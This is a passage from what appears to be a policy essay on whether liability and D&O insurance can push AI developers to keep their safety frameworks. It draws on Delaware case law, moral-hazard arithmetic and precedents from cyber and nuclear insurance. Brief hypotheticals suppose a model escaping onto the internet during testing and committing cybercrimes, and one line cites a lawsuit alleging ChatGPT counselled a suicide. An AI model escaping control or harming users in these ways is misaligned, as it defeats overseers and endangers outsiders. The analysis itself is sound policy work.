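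The argument for letting companies insure against punitive damages fails if insurers base premiums on company size and ignore safeguards. A ban on such insurance may work better for a company rich enough to pay the award itself, such as Alphabet, because the company then bears the cost however badly insurers measure the risk. The choice is harder for a start-up that could not pay, because under a ban it has little to lose and its insurer has no reason to check its safeguards.

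## Directors' and officers' insurance for failures of safety oversight

Companies usually pay liability claims and punitive damages, but their directors decide whether to weaken a safety framework. A director who might have to pay personally would have an extra reason to object. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance removes most of the risk of paying personally, but insurers could in principle use the cover to influence how boards oversee safety.

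### The three parts of the cover

A D&O policy usually has three parts:

- Side A pays for individual directors and officers when the company cannot reimburse them, because it is insolvent or the law does not allow it.
- Side B repays the company when it has reimbursed them itself.
- Side C covers claims against the company. For a listed company, it usually applies only to investors' lawsuits over the company's securities, such as a claim that it misled people who bought its shares.

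Safety failures often lead to a derivative suit, in which stockholders sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Delaware law lets a company pay its directors' legal costs in such a suit but, on the usual reading, not the settlement, because the company would be returning what the directors had paid it. However, Section 145(g) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets the company buy insurance for losses it cannot reimburse, so Side A coverage, which insures directors against those losses, can pay the settlement.

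### The duty to oversee critical risks

Delaware judges trace the duty of oversight to the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting critical risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Even gross negligence is not enough for a breach, because the directors must know they are failing to do their job. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

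*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a plaintiff could still get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and some customers died. The company recalled all its products and ran so short of cash that it took private-equity money on terms that diluted its stockholders, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. A stockholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker.

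Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, led to a similar ruling. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Judge Zurn (2021) let stockholders pursue the directors both for having no reporting system and for ignoring warnings. The judge had to rely on the stockholders' account at that stage. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019.

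In August 2026 the same judge dismissed a second suit against Boeing's board. A door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, had blown off a 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and a new safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The stockholders spent 95 pages of their complaint describing reports the directors had received, which they called red flags. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, thought that using the reports this way risked turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

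The judge in the Boeing case held that a red flag must warn of lawbreaking or serious harm and must resemble what later went wrong. One set of reports showed that employees kept wrongly certifying manufacturing steps from 2021 to 2023, and that Boeing's efforts to fix the problem had brought no meaningful improvement. She did not count these reports as a red flag because management was still working on the problem.

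Zurn also distinguished ordinary business risk, over which directors have wide discretion, from breaches of the law. If directors heard from the safety staff, debated a revision that weakened the safety framework and approved it, a Delaware judge would probably treat it as a business decision, even if a catastrophe followed. But California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under its law, so directors who learned of repeated breaches and did nothing would be ignoring a violation of law. The oversight duty, like rescission, is therefore more effective against hidden non-compliance than against a board that openly weakens its framework.

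Investors may find it easier to sue over what a company says about safety. After the door-plug accident, a federal judge allowed a securities class action against Boeing to proceed. A listed developer could face a similar claim if it told investors it followed its safety framework when it did not. Side C would normally cover such a claim.

### Who paid in the Boeing and Wells Fargo cases

The first Boeing suit ended in a $237.5 million settlement. According to AP's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021), the directors' insurers agreed to pay that sum to Boeing, minus fees and expenses, and neither the directors nor Boeing had to pay anything. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) put the crashes' cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1 percent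 of it.

Boeing also agreed to create the safety committee, separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, and have at least three directors with relevant expertise. These reforms may have mattered more than the money. They did not prevent the door-plug accident, but the committee's records helped the directors defeat the second suit.

Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' consent to meet sales targets. Stockholders sued 20 current and former directors and officers of the bank, and the insurers paid the bank $240 million. The bank agreed to pay the stockholders' lawyers, who expected to ask for up to $68 million, according to American Banker's *In a twist, Wells Fargo gets $240M payout in latest phony-accounts settlement*. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the stockholders, calls the settlement the largest insurer-funded derivative settlement in history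 on its page *Wells Fargo & Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

The defendants contributed nothing to the $240 million, but some executives lost pay. The bank acknowledged that the facts alleged in the lawsuit were a significant factor in its decisions to reduce or cancel compensation. Lieff Cabraser's *$320M Wells Fargo Derivative Suit Settlement Granted Final Approval* (2020) mentions clawbacks of stock grants, in which the bank took back shares it had awarded. Unlike an insured settlement, a clawback costs the executive money directly. An AI developer's board could use clawbacks to enforce its safety framework without involving an insurer.

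The money in both settlements went to the companies, not to the crash victims' families or the bank's customers, who had to seek compensation by other means.

### Why settlement keeps the insurance in place

D&O policies exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit. This conduct exclusion rarely defeats cover even in the worst oversight cases, although a *Caremark* plaintiff has to prove bad faith. The exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed has established the misconduct, and if the parties settle first, there is no such judgment.

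Suppose stockholders claim $1 billion from directors who have $250 million of insurance and $50 million of their own. If the stockholders prove at trial that the directors deliberately broke the law, the insurers may refuse to pay, leaving the stockholders with $50 million. If the stockholders settle before judgment, they can collect up to $250 million from the insurers, and the directors keep their own money. Stronger evidence of deliberate misconduct makes a verdict riskier for both sides.

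The Delaware Supreme Court considered such a case in *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021). David Murdock, the chief executive of the food company Dole, had taken the company private. After a trial, a judge found that he and another executive had committed fraud in the deal and breached their duty of loyalty. They settled before the judgment became final, and RSUI, one of the insurers, refused to contribute. The court ruled against RSUI, applying Delaware law rather than California's, which bans insuring wilful acts. It found no public policy against insuring fraud, relying partly on section 145(g), and held that the policy's fraud exclusion did not apply without a final judgment on the fraud.

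Since 2022, section 145(g) has also allowed a company's captive insurer to cover its directors. The policy must exclude deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law, but the exclusion again applies only after a final judgment. A developer that disliked an outside insurer's safety conditions could therefore use a captive instead.

### Whether D&O insurers monitor boards

In the 2000s the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied whether D&O insurers restrain badly run companies. They interviewed underwriters, brokers, claims managers, lawyers and corporate risk managers, and published their findings in articles such as *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) and a book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). Underwriters said they examined a company's governance, including its culture and its executives' character, before selling a policy, and charged riskier companies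 more. But insurers did almost nothing to monitor boards after selling a policy, and seldom made cover depend on better governance.

Baker and Griffith doubted that higher premiums would change managers' behaviour, because the premium was a small cost for a large company. Stockholders also generally could not see the premium, so Baker and Griffith proposed that companies disclose their premiums and cover.

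Their interviews are good evidence of how insurers behaved at the time, but they cannot show whether insurance makes directors less careful. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) looked for such an effect in takeovers by Canadian companies and found that the stock market reacted worse when the acquiring company's executives had more D&O cover. The cover may have made those executives less careful, or executives planning risky deals may have bought more of it.

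Insurers share large D&O programmes, which gives each of them less reason to monitor. Suppose 25 insurers each take an equal share of a developer's programme, and a $1 million inspection would cut their total expected claims by $5 million. An insurer that paid for the inspection alone would save only $200,000 in claims, so it would not inspect, although the group would gain $4 million. The insurers would have to agree to split the cost.

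D&O specialists have begun to consider AI. On The D&O Diary, a blog about D&O insurance, Sarah Abrams discusses a family's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT counselled their son on how to kill himself. She asks whether D&O insurers should consider the risk that such harms will lead to claims against directors. If Baker and Griffith's findings still hold, insurers may ask more questions before each renewal but are unlikely to check much in between.

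### The White House Accord and Sacks's suggestion

A recent agreement could give D&O insurers more to examine. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

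1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

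The accord has no legal force, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It says companies "should" adopt these controls, and the signatories committed to doing so even if no law requires it, according to Mascellino. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Sarah Myers West of the non-profit AI Now told the Associated Press, in a report the newspaper carried, that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports found in earlier voluntary commitments. A developer could probably meet all four points while following a weak safety framework.

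A board safety committee would still matter in an oversight suit. Boeing had none before the 737 MAX crashes, and a developer that had one could more easily show that it had tried to monitor safety. But its directors would also have read the safety team's reports, so stockholders would be more likely to accuse them of ignoring warnings.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could strengthen the accord. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Hindustan Times republished as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, he wrote on social media that an insurer could in some circumstances deny D&O cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the accord. Directors who feared this would have a personal reason to make sure the company dealt with the issue.

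### Testing the suggestion

An insurer cannot refuse a claim merely because a safety report exists. The report might help to prove deliberate misconduct, but the conduct exclusion would still require a final judgment. The report would be more useful as evidence that the developer misstated the risk when it applied for cover. D&O applications often ask whether anyone who would be insured knows of facts likely to lead to a claim. If the directors answered no after reading an alarming report, the insurer might try to rescind the policy or rely on an exclusion for known problems.

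Large companies usually negotiate two protections against this. A severability clause prevents the insurer from holding one person's knowledge or false statement against another. With non-rescindable cover, the insurer gives up the right to undo the policy, at least for Side A.

Suppose a developer's safety team warns the board's safety committee in December that models under test could escape onto the internet. In January the developer buys D&O insurance and states that no insured person knows of any likely claim. In June a model escapes and damages customers' systems, and stockholders bring a derivative suit.

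| Terms of the policy | Committee members who read the warning | Other directors, who did not know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | May lose cover | May lose cover |
| Severability only | May lose cover | Keep cover |
| Non-rescindable Side A | Keep cover, unless an exclusion applies | Keep cover |

The company's own cover, Side C, is more vulnerable because severability clauses commonly treat the company as knowing what its chief executive and chief financial officer know. A warning that reached either of them could therefore affect that cover.

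If the safety team instead gave its warning in February, the January statement would be true. D&O policies normally cover only claims made while they are in force, but most let the insured report a problem that may lead to a claim. A lawsuit over that problem then falls under the current policy, even if it is filed years later. The developer would therefore protect its cover by telling the insurer promptly, although the insurer could exclude related problems from the next policy.

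Sacks's suggestion is therefore plausible but narrow. It applies mainly when a developer buys new or larger cover, since insurers usually ask for fresh statements then. Anthropic and OpenAI may well be buying such cover as they prepare to list their shares.

### Whether directors would want fewer reports

If severability is the only protection, a director who reads the safety reports may lose cover while a director who avoids them keeps it. Independent directors might then refuse to join the safety committee, or ask staff to brief them orally. Staff might also hesitate to put serious concerns in writing.

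Reporting is already sensitive at some developers. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the same AP report in the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees unsure of those policies would have another reason to stay silent if a report could cause their directors to lose their insurance.

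Delaware's oversight duty gives directors the opposite incentive. Boeing's directors failed to get the first suit dismissed, when they had no regular safety reports, but got the second dismissed, when they had many. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the first decision that boards should document their oversight in records they can show to stockholders who demand them. Avoiding safety reports to keep D&O cover would therefore make directors more likely to face claims that require it. Directors would probably still want reports, but might prefer cautious wording that reveals less.

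An insurer could reduce this problem by penalising inaction. The policy could state that no internal safety report would by itself affect cover, but that the premium would rise if the board committee left a serious finding unresolved for 90 days. The outside auditor could confirm whether the company had resolved it. This matches the oversight duty, under which directors are liable for knowingly ignoring a warning. It would also work with non-rescindable cover, because the policy would stay in force. However, the company would normally pay the higher premium, so the increase would have to be large enough for the board to care.

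## Moral hazard, and whether conditions and monitoring offset it

Insurance that spares directors from paying removes one of their reasons to be careful, and a developer's own liability cover can have the same effect on the whole company. This is known as moral hazard, and it does not require dishonesty, since a company may stop paying for a safeguard that no longer saves it money.

An insurer can charge a lower premium when it observes that a developer is taking care, or refuse to pay a claim when it finds that care was lacking. Either approach works only if the insurer catches enough lapses.

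### A $5 million safeguard

Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The developer owes damages whether or not it was careless, and it wants the lowest average cost.

An uninsured developer with enough money to pay damages would pay an average of $20 million a year without the safeguard. With the safeguard, it expects to pay $10 million in damages plus $5 million for the safeguard itself, or $15 million, so it keeps the safeguard.

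Now suppose the developer has full insurance at a premium that stays the same whatever it does. The safeguard still costs $5 million a year but no longer saves the developer anything, so it drops the safeguard. An insurer that foresees this will charge $20 million a year. If the developer could prove that it kept the safeguard, it would pay a fair premium of $10 million plus $5 million for the safeguard, which is $5 million less in total. It should therefore welcome monitoring that costs less than $5 million a year.

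Suppose next that the insurer charges $20 million but takes $10 million off for clients that keep the safeguard. A developer that claims the discount and quietly drops the safeguard saves $5 million, but loses $10 million if the insurer catches it. The developer therefore takes care if the insurer catches more than half of all lapses. In general, the condition is

*d > c ÷ D*

where *d* is the chance that the insurer detects a lapse, *c* is the cost of the safeguard and *D* is the discount at stake. A bigger penalty can make up for weaker detection. If a lapse cost the developer $20 million instead of $10 million, the insurer would need to catch only a little over a quarter of lapses.

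Inspecting every client every year is expensive. The insurer could instead charge everyone the same, investigate only after a loss, and void the cover of any client that had dropped the safeguard. With 50 clients that each have a 2 percent chance of a loss, it would expect about one investigation a year instead of 50 inspections. A developer then keeps the safeguard if

*d > c ÷ (p × A)*

where *p* is the chance of a loss without the safeguard and *A* is what the developer would lose if it had to pay for the harm itself. For a developer with $1 billion, *p × A* is $20 million, so the insurer has to catch more than 25 percent of lapses. A developer with $300 million can lose only $300 million. For that company *p × A* is $6 million, and the insurer has to catch more than 83 percent. If the developer has $250 million or less, even certain detection is not enough.

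| Arrangement | Developer with $1 billion | Developer with $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Takes care | Does not take care |
| Full cover, flat premium | Does not take care | Does not take care |
| Full cover, $10 million discount for care | Takes care if the insurer catches over 50 percent of lapses | Takes care if the insurer catches over 50 percent of lapses |
| Full cover, void if a lapse comes to light after a loss | Takes care if the insurer catches over 25 percent of lapses | Takes care if the insurer catches over 83 percent of lapses |

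Without insurance, the developer with $300 million skips the safeguard because spending $5 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $3 million. The discount can persuade it to adopt the safeguard. The developer with $1 billion would adopt the safeguard without insurance, so even well-monitored insurance only restores that level of care.

A discount also works on managers who underestimate the risk. If they think the chance of a loss is 0.5 percent, not 2 percent, they expect losing cover to cost them at most $5 million a year. That is no more than the safeguard costs, so the threat of losing cover gives them no reason to pay for it. But the insurer sets the discount by its own estimate of the risk, and a developer without the safeguard loses that discount whatever its managers believe.

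The example assumes full cover, but real policies have limits. With a $300 million limit, the developer with $1 billion would have to pay for the other $700 million of harm itself. The safeguard cuts that expected cost by $7 million, so the developer keeps the safeguard even at a flat premium. But the insurer's expected claims fall by only $3 million, so it cannot justify a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard. Trout points out that moral hazard generally grows with the policy limit. When a rich developer has a small policy, moral hazard is a minor worry, but the insurer also has little influence.

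### How much a premium can change

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that if the law required catastrophe cover, policies of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost about 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year. On a $300 million limit, that is $18 million to $30 million a year, so a developer that went from the bottom of the range to the top would pay $12 million more. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the increase would be 0.06 percent of revenue.

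Premiums for the policies that developers already buy can vary even less. According to Trout, typical premiums are 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit for technology errors and omissions insurance and 0.05 to 0.5 percent for cyber insurance. On the same $300 million limit, cyber premiums would range from $150,000 to $1.5 million.

Comparing the extra premium with revenue is somewhat unfair, because a developer decides about one safeguard at a time. An extra $12 million is well above the cost of the $5 million safeguard in the example, and might be enough to make the developer keep an evaluation team or a monitoring system. It would not be enough to make the developer keep a promise to delay a release. If a two-month delay cost just 1 percent of a year's revenue, the developer would lose $200 million. Premiums can therefore make a developer keep its cheaper promises, but not those that would slow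 it down in a race with competitors.

A premium increase could exceed the legal penalty for the same conduct. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's transparency law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

An insurer that cannot price a safeguard can refuse to sell cover without it. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, and Trout imagines an AI insurer requiring protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model. But a developer that can pay its own damages loses little by going without a fairly priced policy, so refusal matters mainly when customers, lenders or the law require cover.

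### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers could control risky conduct better than the government. A shorter version from the Cato Institute, a think tank, explains insurers' incentives to do so. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win clients. Once it has sold a policy at a fixed price, it also gains from every accident avoided. Government officials lack these incentives because their pay does not depend on results, and agencies often inspect only a small sample of the conduct they regulate.

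Ben-Shahar and Logue also like that a premium lets clients decide whether to adopt a safety measure. A regulator has to decide whether to require the measure of everyone, while an insurer only has to price the reduction in risk, and the clients who can adopt the measure cheaply will do so.

Some precautions protect other people as well as the person who pays for them. Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, deters car thieves generally, so individual owners have too little reason to buy it. An insurer that covers many car owners gets more of the benefit, and Ben-Shahar and Logue say insurers often give a 20 percent discount to owners who install it. AI safety research may have the same problem. A developer that finds a better way to contain its agents pays the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the method. An insurer that covered all of these developers would have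 more reason to pay for the research.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument rests on monitoring as well as premiums. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste, and product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels. An AI insurer would have to do something much closer to these inspections than to reading a safety framework.

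The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz took the opposite side in 2022. Trout summarises the sceptics' view as saying that insurers' efforts to control their clients are a "Band-Aid" for a problem that insurance created. Trout also reports Abraham and Schwarcz's point about competition. Suppose an insurer spends $4 million developing a better test for dangerous capabilities, and the test cuts one client's expected claims by $3 million a year. At the next renewal, a competitor that spent nothing on the test can offer that client a lower price. The first insurer may never recover the $4 million, and if it expects this, it will not develop the test.

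Both camps accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialised insurers can be quite effective at it. Much of the disagreement is about what monitored insurance should be compared with. An insurer that monitors its clients can fairly easily reduce harm more than one that doesn't. But a legislature deciding whether to promote insurance needs to know whether monitored insurance reduces harm compared with no insurance. In the worked example, it does so only for the developer that could not pay its damages.

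Trout's framework, discussed below, tries to identify when insurance does better. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain business if governments relied on insurance. Trout discloses this interest, and says that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

### Evidence from drivers, polluters and police

Research on car insurance supports both sides. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Trout reports that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and that the volunteers then became 30 percent safer. The improvement matters more to the debate, since attracting careful drivers does not make anyone more careful. But Trout also cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when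 more drivers took out insurance.

These results are compatible because Cohen and Dehejia studied how insurance itself affects driving, while Jin and Vasserman studied what monitoring adds when drivers are already insured. Drivers are also much easier to monitor than AI developers, because a device in the car can record speed and braking directly. A developer's insurer would have to observe testing and security work, which nobody can reduce to a few readings.

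Research on pollution suggests that insurance reduces harm more effectively for large accidents than for small ones. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground storage tanks to see whether private insurance with risk-based premiums reduces environmental accidents. Trout counts their work among several studies in which insurance reduced harm on balance for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, he cites two studies of Chinese environmental liability insurance. Shiyi Chen and colleagues found evidence of moral hazard, and Beibei Shi and colleagues found, in Trout's reading, a weak improvement at best.

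Ease of inspection, as well as the size of the accident, may explain the difference. An underwriter can find out a tank's age and material, which are hard for the owner to fake, while day-to-day emissions depend more on how staff run a factory. If ease of inspection does matter, the research is less encouraging for AI, where catastrophic risks depend heavily on staff conduct and are hard to inspect. Comparisons between insured and uninsured companies can also mislead, because a company that expects to pollute has more reason to buy insurance.

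Trout cites Judson Boomhower's research on drilling companies, bankruptcy and insurance as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety among companies that could not pay for the damage they might cause. The research fits the example of the developer with $300 million.

Police work is in one respect a better comparison for an AI safety framework than tanks or drilling, because a police department's risk depends largely on written rules and whether officers follow them. Trout lists John Rappaport's article on how private insurers regulate American police departments among the main success stories. He observes that nearly all of these stories involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. But he lists Marcos Mendoza's research on insurance for civil rights claims against school districts among the failures. Schools also have written rules that staff may ignore, so clear rules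 alone are evidently not enough.

Trout also gives an example from workplace safety. In the 1910s, American workers' compensation laws made employers clearly liable for injuries, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Trout says better technology and safety practices halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over those years, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that safety improved when insurers based premiums on an employer's own injury record, especially at larger firms.

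### When insurers have reason to act

Trout's framework explains these mixed results. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where companies already take too little care, and that it does so only if insurers put enough work into preventing losses to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

He finds several reasons why AI developers take too little care, besides the race for market share and the risk of insolvency. Safety research is expensive for the developer that does it but easy for others to copy. One developer's catastrophe would damage the whole industry's reputation, yet each would rather the others paid to prevent it. A government might rescue an industry it considered vital. Founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident, and the developer that moves fastest is quite likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

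Trout thinks the scope for improvement is greatest for large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers who dislike an unsafe product can put pressure on the developer by buying from someone else, but people harmed by a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes can't, because they were never customers.

The second step is harder for AI insurers, but frontier developers are few and large, which makes each one worth studying closely. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of their attention. An insurer might well send an engineer to visit a developer with a $300 million policy, while a small business would only have to fill in a form.

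However, insurers usually enter a new market by selling small limits with many exclusions and learning about the risk from claims. This is a sensible way to learn about frequent small losses, but it tells them very little about a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Many insurers avoid the risk altogether, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers do more work in advance when they cannot avoid a large exposure, as with nuclear plants, which their insurer inspects and rates for safety.

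An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit from its safety research, and Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Mutuals have a further advantage because their clients own them and share in any savings. Trout therefore favours a specialised insurer for frontier developers, preferably a mutual, and thinks the law would have to bring it about.

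The framework is a useful list of what to look for, but Trout says he does not try to quantify how much insurers could improve matters, and that policymakers will have to use their judgment. His conclusion that AI insurance has great potential is therefore also a judgment. It is consistent with the pollution studies, but those cover industries in which insurers could already observe what they were insuring.

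### Cyber insurers and the cost of being sued

Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI insurance, and its record on prevention is poor. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) trace cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal information. People whose data had leaked began to sue, and insurers sold cover for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

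Insurers found it hard to tell which clients were secure. They relied mainly on questionnaires, which can miss important details. For example, a company may truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A thorough technical inspection would reveal more, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers feared that intrusive checks would drive clients to their competitors.

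Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. In the worked example's terms, the discount *D* was close to zero, and detection cannot restore the incentive if a company loses nothing by being caught.

Insurers also misjudged the overall level of risk. Companies did not have to report most kinds of attack, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums in response.

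Schwarcz and Wolff's most serious criticism concerns the investigation after an attack, which lawyers supplied by the insurer often oversee. Those lawyers may not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use the record against it. Omitting this information can reduce what the company and its insurer have to pay, but it does nothing to prevent the next attack and deprives the insurer of evidence about which safeguards work. Trout, who disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff on much else, accepts that this sometimes happens, and adds that the lawyers may even stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked.

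Cyber insurers have had some success in getting clients to adopt security controls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' early nervousness about the risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers now agree on requiring endpoint detection, which monitors a company's computers for signs of an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers require some controls, but doubt that insurers know which ones matter most or can ensure that clients maintain them. The dispute between Travelers and International Control Services over the latter's authentication supports this doubt, because Travelers discovered the alleged gap only after an attack. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

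Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. Even a premium that ignores safeguards and depends only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its products rises with activity, which discourages reckless expansion. He is right about the direction of the effect, but it would be small at the prices he reports. If a developer doubled its deployment and its premium doubled from $18 million to $36 million, the extra $18 million would hardly matter to a company whose revenue had grown by billions.

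The gap between liability and harm could be a particular problem for an adherence condition. In many lawsuits the victim has to prove that the developer was negligent, and a broken promise from the developer's published safety policy is useful evidence. A liability insurer could reduce that risk by making sure the developer keeps its promises or, more cheaply, by advising it to promise less. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh that found similar behavior among employment insurers, which mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did less to make workplaces fairer or healthier.

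Competition among insurers offers little protection against this, since clients would probably welcome the advice. Even the dominant specialist insurer that Trout favours might have reason to give it. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping the common standard low. The insurer would want every developer to meet the standard but might oppose raising it.

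Both sides of the debate support disclosure laws as a partial remedy. Trout says cyber insurers and their clients put more effort into preventing harm once breach notification laws made incidents harder to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI incident reporting now. They point out that Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California's breach law, partly because officials had hoped insurers would collect the data.

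Schwarcz and Wolff expect stricter liability to produce more legal manoeuvring and symbolic safeguards, while Trout wants developers to be liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. On safety frameworks specifically, Trout has the better argument. If a developer must pay compensation for a catastrophe regardless of fault, a vaguer framework will not help it avoid paying, and its insurer has much more reason to care whether the tests work.

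## How liability insurers have excluded new catastrophic risks

Exclusions remove an insurer's reason to check a developer's safety tests. Since the 1950s, insurers have repeatedly excluded new catastrophic risks. In some cases they later sold the cover separately and inspected the clients who bought it. In others the exclusion stayed, or a government had to share the losses.

### What makes a risk hard to insure

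Insurers can most easily cover losses that happen to their clients independently. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will very rarely exceed $130 million. If a single event would trigger every claim at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but about once in a hundred years the insurer will owe $10 billion, and it needs access to that money every year. If investors want an 8 percent annual return on the capital they put at risk, the $30 million needed beyond the expected $100 million costs $2.4 million a year for independent claims, while the $9.9 billion needed for correlated claims costs $792 million. Correlated losses can therefore make cover unaffordable even when everyone agrees on the odds.

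People seldom agree on the odds of a new risk because there are no past claims to go by. Suppose ten AI developers operated for five years without a catastrophe. If each had a 6 percent chance of causing one every year, the chance of that clean record would be about 5 percent. The record would therefore be evidence against an annual risk as high as 6 percent, but insurers could hardly use it to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

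Long delays before claims arrive create a different problem, which is that clients and underwriters have less reason to be careful. Trout gives the example of asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits decades later, many of them under old occurrence policies. An insurer cannot discourage carelessness by raising a client's premium after a claim if the claim comes 30 years late. A deductible doesn't help either if the client no longer exists. Underwriters may also charge too little, because their successors will deal with the claims.

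Insurers also need a fair idea of what courts will make their clients pay for. Trout takes this lesson from research on the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1970s and 1980s. If the law changes unpredictably, an insurer can't set a reliable price or tell which precautions are worth its money.

### The nuclear exclusion

Nuclear power presented most of these difficulties at once. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies, which soon asked insurers for limits of $50 million to $100 million. A $5 million limit was "a big deal" at the time, according to Butler's 1959 paper *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*. A government report estimated that the complete meltdown of a large reactor could cause between zero and 3,400 deaths and between about $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate the yearly chance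 of a serious accident, while others suggested figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Victims might also develop leukaemia long after an accident.

Insurers built a separate market for nuclear risk and then excluded that risk from their ordinary policies. In spring 1956 they formed two pools, one of shareholder-owned companies and one of mutuals. By 1959 the pools had 246 members and could offer $60 million of liability cover on a single risk. From 1 March 1958 insurers attached nuclear exclusions to their regular liability policies, and the pools' members accepted matching exclusions in their reinsurance contracts. Reinsurers no longer had to fear paying many times for one accident through ordinary policies, so they could afford to back the pools, and they supplied about 30 percent of the money.

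The pools inspected nuclear sites jointly, using staff borrowed from member companies. Under the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, the government promised to cover up to $500 million in losses above the $60 million and required nuclear operators to prove that they could pay claims. Trout writes that governments had to "strong-arm" insurers into offering nuclear cover. Butler's dates suggest a more cooperative start, since one pool accepted its first risk in March 1957, six months before the Act. Insurers did not object to the government covering losses above their limit, but they resisted its taking over the part they could cover themselves.

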